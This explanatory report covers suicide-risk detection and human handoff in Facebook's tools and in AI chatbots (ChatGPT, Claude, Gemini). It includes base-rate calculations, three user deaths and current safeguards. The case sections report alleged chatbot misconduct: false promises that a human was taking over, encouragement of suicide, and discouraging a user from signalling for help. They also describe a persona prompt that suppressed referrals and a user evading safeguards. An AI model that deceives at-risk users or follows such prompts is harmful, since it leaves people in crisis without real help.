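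In the EU, privacy law delayed human review of the posts Facebook's software flagged. The Journal reports that Facebook approached Ireland's data protection regulator about the tool in early 2019. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) announced a partial version for Facebook and Instagram. The software could now make a suspect post less visible, or delete it when very confident that it broke the rules, but could not send it to a reviewer. According to Tech Gist Africa, Tara Hopkins, Instagram's head of public policy in Europe, told reporters that regulators might regard a reviewer's decision to send help as a "mental health assessment". European law gives health data extra protection. As a result, the software could hide a post from someone seeking help without anyone able to respond seeing it, unless another user reported it. The UK got human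 review in April 2022, when the EU was still without it.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still uses the system. Its *Suicide prevention* page describes the same sequence of machine detection, human review and emergency calls, and says Meta uses the technology to get help to people "in many countries". The page says wellness checks have saved lives but gives no outcome figures. The number of referrals has grown, and Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) puts it at over 19,000 worldwide in 2025.

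Meta is now applying the approach to its chatbot. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents who use Instagram's supervision tools when their teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. Staff read every flagged chat before an alert goes out, and Meta sends the alert even if the teenager's intent is unclear. The company is also building a way to contact emergency services about both adults' and teenagers' conversations with Meta AI.

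### How many flags are right

A detector that works well in a clinic can produce mostly false alarms in a general assistant because so few of its users are at risk, even if the detector is just as good at telling suicidal messages from harmless ones.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations in a given week that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 1,500 of every 1,000,000 users would be at risk. A detector with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 97% would catch 1,470 of them and miss 30. It would also wrongly flag 3% of the other 998,500 users, or 29,955 people, so fewer than 5% of its 31,425 flags would be correct.

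In general, if *p* is the share of people at risk (the base rate), the positive predictive value is:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The table applies this formula to a million cases at a time, with sensitivity fixed at 98%. The 0.55% rows use Cerebral's base rate, and 99.7% is roughly CMD-1's specificity over all messages.

| Share at risk | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
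| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15% | 97% | 1,470 | 29,955 | 4.7% |
| 0.15% | 99.7% | 1,470 | 2,996 | 33% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1,470 | 999 | 60% |
| 0.55% | 97% | 5,390 | 29,835 | 15% |
| 0.55% | 99.7% | 5,390 | 2,984 | 64% |
| 5.4% | 97% | 52,920 | 28,380 | 65% |

Raising specificity from 97% to 99.9% removes 29 of every 30 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate of crisis messages. With a detector as good as CMD-1, about two in three flags would be correct at Cerebral, but only one in three in the general assistant.

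The last row shows the effect of Cerebral's filter, which discarded messages with no worrying phrase. Crises made up 5.4% of the remaining messages, ten times their original share. The model's 97% specificity was good enough for those messages but would have been poor for the whole stream.

False flags also take up staff time, which matters to any company with a review team, such as OpenAI. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the 31,425 flags per million users would take about 2,600 hours to review, or a full week's work for 65 people. At 99.9% specificity, five people could review all the flags in a week.

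A chatbot's figures also depend on whether the company counts messages or people. Suppose a detector has 99.9% specificity for each message, and someone who isn't at risk sends 100 messages in a week. If the errors are independent, that person has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag. Real errors will cluster in certain users, such as those with a dark sense of humour, so the share of users falsely flagged would be lower. But a company that tests its detector on single messages may still flag far more people than it expects.

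### How sure to be before acting

Whether 5% is too low depends on what the company does with a flag. Let *p* now be the probability that a particular person is at risk. If the company acts, there is a probability of 1 − *p* that it has raised a false alarm, at a cost of C_FP. If it does nothing, there is a probability of *p* that it has missed someone, at a cost of C_FN. Acting has the lower expected cost when *p* × C_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

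*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

To apply this rule, the Cerebral team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false flags they would be willing to read to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, they settled on 20, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%.

The rule requires accurate probabilities, but CMD-1's were inaccurate, partly because crisis messages made up a third of its training data and only about one in 180 messages in real use. The team therefore chose the cut-off with the lowest total penalty for errors on its own data, a score of 1%.

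A false alarm that shows someone a hotline card causes only a moment's irritation. A miss also does less harm than it might seem, because C_FN is only the good that the card would have done, and few people call the number. If that harm is still 200 times as great as the irritation, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. At a ratio of 1,000 to one, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, which is below the base rate, and the company should show the card to everybody. That result is a reason to question the inputs, because people soon stop noticing a card that is always on the screen, so false alarms do more harm as they multiply.

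A police visit might save a life, so C_FN is large. But C_FP now includes the harms Marks describes, as well as the harm done when people hear about such visits and stop confiding in the chatbot. If a needless visit is as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 50%. If it is a quarter as bad, the threshold is 20%. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them, but only an extreme ratio would justify sending the police on a 5% chance.

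At 97% specificity, the average flag in the example is good enough for showing a hotline card, borderline for staff review like Cerebral's, and far from good enough for a police visit. Even at 99.9% specificity, acting on every flag would send responders to the wrong person four times in ten. Some flags are also weaker than the average and fall well below the threshold.

Human review helps because the reviewer starts with a pool in which risk is much more common, which is also why Cerebral's filter helped. Suppose reviewers read all 31,425 flags and correctly judge 95% of the true flags and 95% of the false ones. They would confirm 1,397 people who are at risk and 1,498 who are not, so about 48% of confirmed cases would be right, ten times the share for the detector alone.

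Unlike Cerebral's and Facebook's detectors, a chatbot can also ask the person directly about suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz report a suggestion that chatbots could act like "gatekeepers", members of the public trained to ask someone about suicide and refer them to help. A direct answer could make the estimated risk much higher or lower before anyone else becomes involved.

Meta's rule for alerting parents amounts to a low threshold for a fairly intrusive response. It makes sense if a needless alert leads only to an awkward family conversation. The alert does much more harm to a teenager whose parents would react with anger, and Meta can't easily tell from a chat how parents would react.

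### When clinicians disagree about who is at risk

The calculations above assume someone knows which 1,500 people are at risk. In practice, the "true" label is usually a clinician's or reviewer's opinion of a piece of text, and their opinions differ.

Five clinical experts separately labelled 200 segments of real conversations from a mental health chatbot for signs of suicide or crisis risk. The researchers then gave one language model five prompts, each telling it to be more sensitive than the last, and compared its answers with the clinicians' consensus. The least sensitive prompt missed 87% of the risky segments. The most sensitive missed none but raised many more false alarms. The model's errors were mostly on segments where the clinicians disagreed. If three clinicians see a risk and two do not, the model is marked wrong for finding none, though a different panel might have voted the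 other way.

Experts disagree even more about how a chatbot should reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Vasan, Djordjevic and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbot responses using the same scoring guide. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and was lowest on the items most critical to safety, including suicide and self-harm. Stanford University (2026) warns that averaging expert ratings doesn't give reliable safety evaluations in such cases. The psychiatrists were judging replies rather than users, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how well clinicians can spot risk.

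Agreement can be high on the simpler question of whether there is any sign of a crisis. Clinicians in the Ash audit agreed on 332 of 343 sessions. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that three AI models used as judges agreed on whether a crisis was present in 2,796 of 3,000 items, though they differed much more over how well the chatbot had handled it. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Cerebral's labellers agreed on 92.8% of a random sample of 300 messages. But when crises are rare, people who mark nearly everything as harmless will agree most of the time, whatever their skill.

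Even small disagreements between clinicians about who is at risk can make a detector's accuracy impossible to determine. If clinicians couldn't agree about 1% of the 998,500 users whom the example treats as not at risk, almost 10,000 people would be in dispute, more than six times the number at risk. A company then couldn't tell whether its detector had a specificity of 99.9% or 99%, and so whether 60% of its flags were right or about 13%.

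The 200-segment study argues that better models won't remove this uncertainty and proposes designing around it. In its design, a very sensitive detector runs separately from the chatbot. When the detector finds a possible crisis, the chatbot keeps supporting the person under stricter safety rules. A false alarm would then do the user much less harm than one that led to a police visit or suddenly ended the conversation.

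## Deaths of ChatGPT users in which no person was alerted

Cerebral and Facebook sent flagged messages to staff. Three ChatGPT users who died by suicide in 2025 had told the chatbot about their suicidal thoughts, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI alerted anyone. They were Adam Raine (16), Zane Shamblin (23) and Sophie Rottenberg (29). The parents of Raine and Shamblin are suing OpenAI, and much of the public account of their sons' chats consists of allegations that no court has tested. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue, but her mother has shared the chat log with journalists.

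### Adam Raine

Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored each of his messages and images for signs of self-harm. It flagged 377 messages, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature, which keeps facts about a user between conversations, had recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline".

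His parents say OpenAI could have stopped these conversations or sent the messages for human review, but did neither. They point out that ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Privacy is a good reason to hesitate before calling the police, but a much weaker reason not to have a trained reviewer look at the account of a 16-year-old whose messages were being flagged more every month.

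If limited to messages that scored above 90%, that review would have covered only 23 messages over several months. OpenAI would have had to apply the same rule to all its users, and outsiders don't know how many ChatGPT messages score that high. But 20 flags a week on one account are much harder to dismiss as false positives than a single flag. A novelist working on a dark book could still trigger that many, so the sensible next step is to have a person read the messages rather than to send an ambulance.

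On the day Raine died, he uploaded an image that his parents say showed his preparations. The software allegedly scored it 0% for self-harm risk. A system that judged each item separately would have missed the risk, but one that took account of the previous four months would already have been treating him as someone in danger. His parents allege that OpenAI's technology could analyse whole conversations.

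OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). This is compatible with his parents' count of flagged messages, because ChatGPT could have referred him to help after more than a quarter of them without anyone at the company reading any. The figure also supports the case for escalation, since another referral is unlikely to change much for someone who has received dozens and is still writing about suicide.

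Raine's parents also allege that he told ChatGPT he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. If that is accurate, ChatGPT failed to arrange a handoff and also talked him out of one he was considering himself.

### Zane Shamblin

Shamblin finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University in May 2025 and died on 25 July. His parents set out their allegations in The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026). Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera's *Parents say ChatGPT encouraged son to kill himself* (2025), published by CNN, draws on nearly 70 pages of chats from his last night and excerpts from thousands more.

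On 2 June, Shamblin told ChatGPT that he had thought about suicide every day for about two months. The conversation lasted almost four hours and, according to the complaint, included two mentions of a suicide hotline. Kuznia and colleagues found a recommendation to call 988 deep in one long reply.

Two weeks later his parents, who knew nothing about these chats, asked the police for a wellness check because his phone had not left his apartment for days. Officers broke down the door and found him unharmed, wearing noise-cancelling headphones. He phoned his parents while the police were there, and that was the last time they heard his voice. His family had prompted one of the most intrusive responses available because of a phone's location and a dying battery, although his chat history contained far better evidence.

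In early July, after Shamblin sent another message about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT wrote that it was "letting a human take over from here" and told him to "hang tight". It said the person was trained to support him. When Shamblin asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became heavy.

On his last night he talked to ChatGPT for more than four and a half hours. He told it early in the conversation that he intended to end his life that night, and the complaint alleges that it encouraged him. The takeover message appeared only in the last 17 minutes. According to the complaint, ChatGPT sent it five times, included the 988 number once and notified nobody. It answered his final message with a farewell. One of the family's lawyers told CNN that, with so little time left, he was very unlikely to have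 called the number.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that the referral to 988 is "built into model behavior". This means the model itself has to produce the referral, even late in a long conversation, when its safeguards are weaker. A separate detector with its own hotline card would at least not depend on how reliably the model behaves after four hours of conversation.

### Why a false promise of handoff is worse than an unused hotline number

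Someone who sees a hotline number knows they have to make contact themselves, even if they don't call. The message Shamblin received described a handoff already under way. A person who believed it would have a reason to wait instead of calling 988, and might wait for help that wasn't coming when they were most at risk.

A person who has learned that a chatbot's offer of help is false may also distrust a real one. Shamblin had known since early July that the message was false, so he had little reason to take it seriously when it appeared again on his last night. He may also have doubted the real phone number in one of the five messages. Nobody can know whether this affected what he did.

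It is unclear where the message came from. ChatGPT said it was automatic, but this is weak evidence because language models are often wrong about the software around them. The July message called him by name and used the same lower-case style as the rest of the chat, which suggests that the model may have composed it. Engineers could have deleted a fixed notice, but if the model invented the message, OpenAI would have to train it not to offer services that don't exist and test whether the training worked in long conversations.

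The false takeover messages could also mislead the company. If it counted them as handoffs, it would record five for that night, although Shamblin reached nobody. Applying the confirmation rule that 988 centres follow after a rescue would prevent this error.

The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) lists the false message among the family's grounds for claiming that OpenAI deliberately aided a suicide. Joshua Enneking died in August 2025. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law similarly allege that ChatGPT misled him about human review, that no such system existed, and that nobody came to help him.

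### Sophie Rottenberg

Rottenberg had been a public health policy analyst in Washington. In autumn 2024 she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, as her mental health worsened, and she died there in early February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on her chat log of nearly 1,800 pages. She mostly used ChatGPT for things like recipes and cover letters, but she also gave it a prompt, popular on Reddit, that made it act as a therapist called Harry. According to WKBW, the prompt told the chatbot not to refer her to professionals or outside resources and to keep everything private.

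When Laura Reiley's daughter wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT suggested a therapist, a possible consultation about medication, and a safety plan with emergency contacts and the 988 number. It is unclear whether she contacted 988. Reiley told NPR that the advice was easy to ignore, probably because so much of it came as bullet points. When the daughter asked for a farewell note to her parents, ChatGPT refused twice, then wrote one the third time. A human helper would have treated even the first request as an emergency.

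Rottenberg had told ChatGPT plainly that she was at risk, so detecting the danger didn't require a sophisticated classifier, but the information didn't reach anyone who could use it. According to Reiley, her therapist had no idea that she was suicidal. Her parents knew a little more. In an essay reproduced by the blog Up@dawn 2.0 (2025), Reiley writes that in December her daughter told them she was suicidal but presented the crisis as something that would pass. The fullest account was in her ChatGPT log, which her best friend found months after her death.

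Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, noticed that ChatGPT never explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. It could also have helped her work out what to say. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have come out in her relationships, and her daughter might still be alive.

That is plausible but impossible to check, and some people report the opposite experience. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) describes testimonials from users who credit ChatGPT with keeping them alive. One of them, whose partner had died by suicide, valued being able to say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police or alerting someone. Testimonials can come only from people who survived, so they can't establish how often ChatGPT keeps someone alive, but they do show why reporting every disclosure would take away the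 one place where some users feel able to talk.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the deaths

The Raines blame OpenAI's design of GPT-4o, the model their son used. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse discussions of self-harm with one to stay in the conversation, and that it loosened the rules again two months before he died. They also say that in OpenAI's own tests, the model scored 100% on a measure covering self-harm instructions when testers sent a single message, but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations.

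OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It says he told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it and had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company argues he disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. OpenAI also attributes the harm to his "misuse" of the product and notes that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

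The strongest of these arguments is his history of suicidal thoughts. Someone who has had such thoughts for years might have died even without using ChatGPT, and no one can rule that out from a chat log. But this doesn't answer the allegation that ChatGPT made things worse, since people with such a history are the ones a chatbot could most easily harm. The argument that he broke the terms of use is much weaker. So many people bring up suicide in ChatGPT that OpenAI should expect some of them to break a rule against asking about it.

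It is also uncertain whether an alert would have saved any of the three. Shamblin's parents had already sent the police to his door, and Rottenberg was living with her parents, who knew she had been suicidal. The families might have acted differently if they had known how serious the danger was, but that is a guess. Whether OpenAI should have told someone is a separate question from whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. OpenAI's reported defence in the Raine case relies on what ChatGPT told Raine, not on any contact with his family.

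The Shamblins want the court to make ChatGPT end conversations about suicide automatically and to require reports to users' emergency contacts. Such reports would address the failure to alert anyone in their son's case. But ending conversations automatically could leave other users alone in the middle of a crisis, the outcome that Saltz and Leibowicz warn about.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

Both families' cases still appear to be awaiting trial. The California courts have combined many of the private suits over ChatGPT into one coordinated proceeding, and Tech Justice Law, which represents the Shamblins, says their case is part of it. Four more people or families filed suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

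On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was harmful. They say the harms include promoting, assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice, and encouraging delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to make users dependent on it and of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT operates, along with civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

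These suits rest largely on consumer protection law, so they depend on what OpenAI told the public about safety. The states may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Proving that is the hardest part of the families' cases. Florida filed a similar suit in June, and a federal judge has sent it back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

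OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It conceded that no system can be perfect and said it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Raine was a minor, but Shamblin and Rottenberg were adults, so protections for teenagers would not have covered them.

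### Where each handoff broke down

A more sensitive detector would probably have made little difference to Raine, because his parents say OpenAI's software was already flagging him 20 times a week. The system lacked a way to escalate those flags. OpenAI could have sent an account to a trained reviewer once flags had built up, or if a user kept writing about suicide after many referrals.

Shamblin received referrals and was even promised a person, but he was never connected to one. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention expert at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to NPR that companies work with services such as 988 so that a trained human could join the chat. Until a company can do that, its chatbot should tell users plainly that they won't reach a person unless they call or text.

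ChatGPT did not pass Rottenberg's disclosure on to anyone, and a reviewer at OpenAI might have had no way to contact her therapist. The most likely way for her to get help was to tell the therapist herself, with the chatbot's encouragement. OpenAI has since added alerts to parents and to contacts chosen by adult users, but Rottenberg had told her chatbot to keep everything private and might well not have chosen a contact.

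## What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do when a user discloses suicidal thoughts

Since those deaths, OpenAI has introduced ways for ChatGPT to alert a parent or friend. As far as the companies have disclosed, ChatGPT is the only one of the three assistants that can do this, and only if the user and the contact both agreed beforehand. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, have concentrated on their hotline cards. All three assistants now respond to suicidal thoughts by offering a crisis line and continuing the conversation, but none brings a counsellor into the chat.

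### How ChatGPT detects risk and responds

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of suicidal thinking, reply supportively, refuse to give instructions for self-harm, and direct the user to a crisis line, a professional or someone they trust. In the United States, ChatGPT can show a card headed "Help is available" with details of the 988 hotline. In August 2025, OpenAI was sending British users to the Samaritans helpline and people in most other countries to the online directory Find a Helpline. Separate software monitors conversations for signs of serious danger, and its flags can lead to an alert.

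The newest change to detection addresses risk that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about worrying things a user said earlier. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If the woman in the earlier example came back the next night with a question that seemed harmless, ChatGPT could interpret it in light of what she had written about not waking up. OpenAI's software allegedly ignored this kind of context when it scored Adam Raine's last image at 0% risk.

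In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but some could still contain serious errors. A false note in a summary might lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal because of something they never said.

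### How many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent

The scale of the problem is known mainly from OpenAI's estimates. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent.

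To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to what counts as a sign of risk, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and used an automated system to look for these signs in real conversations. The woman's passive wish to be dead could count towards the 0.05% of messages, but she would not be among the 0.15% of users, because she has expressed no plan or intent. The share of users who disclose suicidal thoughts of any kind is therefore probably higher than 0.15%.

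False positives could make the estimate too high. OpenAI accepts some of them to catch more real cases, and it doesn't explain in the post whether it corrected the estimate for them. It called the analysis "initial" and warned that small differences in measurement can change the result significantly.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer rate, but ChatGPT's user base had grown to more than 900 million people a week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the old rate, about 1.35 million of them would show explicit signs of planning or intent each week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each person, OpenAI would need about 2,800 full-time reviewers, even with no false positives. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so they can't be reading the conversations of most of these people.

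### Alerts to the parents of teenagers

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025 as part of its parental controls. They work only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts, which either can propose and the other must accept. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, software looks for messages that indicate a serious self-harm concern, and trained reviewers check whether the teenager shows signs of acute distress. If the reviewers think so, the parent gets a text message, email or push notification with links to advice and crisis lines, but can't read the conversation.

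ChatGPT's alerts to parents are on by default once the accounts are linked, but either the parent or the teenager can unlink them. OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does this. Only one parent or guardian can link to each teenager, so an alert may go to a parent who is travelling while the other is at home. The alerts also stop when OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older, so mistaking a teenager for an adult would end them too early.

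The security company Bitdefender reported that OpenAI would try to reach a parent within a few hours. It also reported critics' concern that the teenagers most at risk may refuse to link their accounts. This is a serious weakness, because an alert like this could have reached the parents of Raine, who was 16, only if he had agreed to the link. In an update, OpenAI called families' engagement with the controls "encouraging" but gave no figures.

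### How Trusted Contact works

Adults can use Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its later help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe these steps:

1. The user chooses one adult in ChatGPT's settings and enters that person's email address and, preferably, phone number.
2. ChatGPT sends an invitation explaining the role. The person has a week to accept, and if they don't, the user can choose someone else.
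3. Monitoring software flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
4. ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with them first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. Trained reviewers assess the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It explains that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It includes no quotations or transcript.

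The warning in step 4 is one of the best parts of the design. It gives users a chance to call their contact before OpenAI does anything, and it keeps them from discovering afterwards that ChatGPT secretly reported them. The drawback is that users can remove their contact at any time, so someone who doesn't want help may be able to do so after seeing the warning and before the reviewers finish.

OpenAI also promises that a conversation won't go to human review if the user sees no warning. Because the warning is about notifying a contact, an adult who hasn't named one apparently gets no human review for suicide risk, however alarming their messages are. Review ought to depend on how much danger the user is in, rather than on whether they named a contact beforehand.

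An hour's review may be too long for someone whose intent formed a few minutes ago, but it would be soon enough in some other cases. Zane Shamblin's last conversation with ChatGPT lasted more than four and a half hours, and he disclosed his intention early. Even after a fast review, the contact may not respond quickly. If the woman had named a friend as her contact and her messages at one in the morning had led to an alert, it might have arrived at two, while the friend was asleep. OpenAI warns that a contact may not be available and that the feature is not an emergency service. It describes no way to check that the contact has read the message or reached the user, whereas centres in the 988 network must try to confirm that responders reached the person.

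The short message protects the user's privacy, but the contact won't know whether the user has a plan. OpenAI's sample message tells contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe, and that they should call emergency services if they are worried about immediate danger. An alert could therefore lead to a police visit even though OpenAI hasn't called the police. A friend who knows the user well would have to decide whether to call without having seen the conversation that worried the reviewers.

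### Why few people may know about Trusted Contact

In September 2026 NPR looked at how ChatGPT tells users about the feature. The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen a prompt about it. A colleague then created a new account, and the sign-up process didn't mention it either. When the reporter asked about the feature in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app, and described it correctly only after she insisted that it existed.

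The check was informal, but OpenAI's answers largely confirmed the problem. A spokesperson said that Trusted Contact wasn't yet available in voice mode and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone typing about suicidal thoughts. A suggestion at that point may come too late, because the contact has to accept the invitation before the feature works. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

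Clinicians disagree about how much the feature will help, though none of those NPR quoted rejected it. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chat log, found the setup fairly simple when she tried it, but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Her nonprofit runs support groups for people who have suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts. In focus groups earlier in 2026, members said they would like to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. These members already know how much other people can help in a crisis, so they may be more willing to use the feature than someone who has never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts.

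Jennifer Lockman doubted that a chatbot could overcome a suicidal person's feeling of being a burden, and pointed out that it can't replace a trained clinician who helps a patient decide whom to choose. She still saw the feature as another opportunity for human support. Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, was more enthusiastic and argued that choosing a person in advance makes it easier to reach out when it matters. His organisation worked with OpenAI on the feature, so his assessment isn't independent.

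Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins suggested offering the feature to all users before they are in an emergency. OpenAI could do this easily by asking for an emergency contact when someone creates an account, as a doctor's office does, and letting people skip the question. This wouldn't help people with nobody to name, but users would no longer have to find the setting themselves.

### OpenAI's policy on calling the police

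In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police. The following month it said it was working out when to contact the police or emergency services about a teenager, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Sam Altman, its chief executive, suggested that alerting the authorities might be "reasonable" when minors express suicidal intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

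The most recent detailed statement is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. For users at risk of harming themselves, the statement lists crisis resources, encouragement to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, advice to seek emergency help. It also mentions the alerts to parents. The policy for adults therefore seems the same as in August 2025. It is less clear whether the exception for teenagers ever took effect. Bitdefender reported that OpenAI might call the police if it couldn't reach a parent, but the current help page describes only alerts to parents.

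False alarms and the risk of discouraging users from disclosing suicidal thoughts are good reasons not to call the police about most users. The exception for teenagers is easier to defend because it would apply only after a trained reviewer had judged the danger to be real and OpenAI had tried a less intrusive response. Counsellors at 988 follow a similar order, although they can also ask the person what is happening.

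### Claude's classifier and hotline card

Anthropic trains Claude to respond with care and suggest human help. It also runs a separate classifier that scans active conversations and can trigger a hotline card, which Anthropic calls a banner. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Anthropic's current help page, explains that the card comes from this detection system and not from Claude. The card can therefore appear even if Claude handles the conversation badly.

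The threshold for showing the card is low because Anthropic would rather show it unnecessarily than miss someone who needs it. According to Anthropic's published protocol, detection covers people who may be suicidal, people asking how to help someone else, and fiction with suicide or self-harm as a major theme. Novelists may find the card annoying, but they can dismiss it, and using or ignoring it doesn't affect their accounts.

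Once the card has appeared, it doesn't return for about two hours. This should make people less likely to ignore it, but the woman might dismiss the card at one o'clock, when she is exhausted and sad, and be in much greater danger by two. Until the card could appear again, any further referral would have to come from Claude's own replies.

The crisis lines on the card come from ThroughLine, an organisation that maintains a verified directory of services. Anthropic said in December 2025 that the directory covered more than 170 countries. The card lists services suited to the person's location, which in the United States include 988 and Crisis Text Line. OpenAI's referrals to Find a Helpline also lead to ThroughLine's directory. Sharing a directory saves each company from checking hundreds of phone numbers, but an outdated entry could misdirect users of both assistants.

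Anthropic now also offers a digital safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. Users can complete it anonymously in about five minutes, in any of nine languages, and Anthropic suggests doing so while waiting for a helpline to answer. This is a sensible use of the wait, which could get longer if chatbots refer more people. But Saltz and Leibowicz describe safety planning as collaborative, and evidence about plans made with a clinician or counsellor may not apply to plans people write alone.

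Anthropic sends nothing about the conversation to Koko or to the helplines, and it doesn't describe any alert to family or friends. When a concern reaches it in another way, such as a report from another user, it follows an internal procedure to assess how specific and imminent the risk is. The published protocol doesn't specify what staff can do if they conclude that someone is in immediate danger.

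Claude has no equivalent of ChatGPT's parental alerts because Anthropic requires users to be at least 18. If a user mentions being younger, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. This keeps some teenagers off a product designed for adults, but a 16-year-old who had lied about their age could lose the account without any parent learning about their suicidal thoughts.

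Anthropic's December 2025 test results are for the Claude 4.5 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-turn scenarios. These figures measure what the model wrote, not how many suicidal users the classifier misses. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found in March that Claude showed crisis resources when its testers signalled a crisis, including a way to call or text 988 directly. Claude kept to this response when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

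### Gemini's help panel

Google redesigned Gemini's hotline card in April 2026. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes two levels of response. If a conversation suggests that someone may need information about mental health, Gemini shows a panel headed "Help is available". If the conversation indicates a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, Gemini shows a "one-touch" version that lets the user call, text or chat with a crisis line or visit its website. In the United States, this is the 988 website, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards*.

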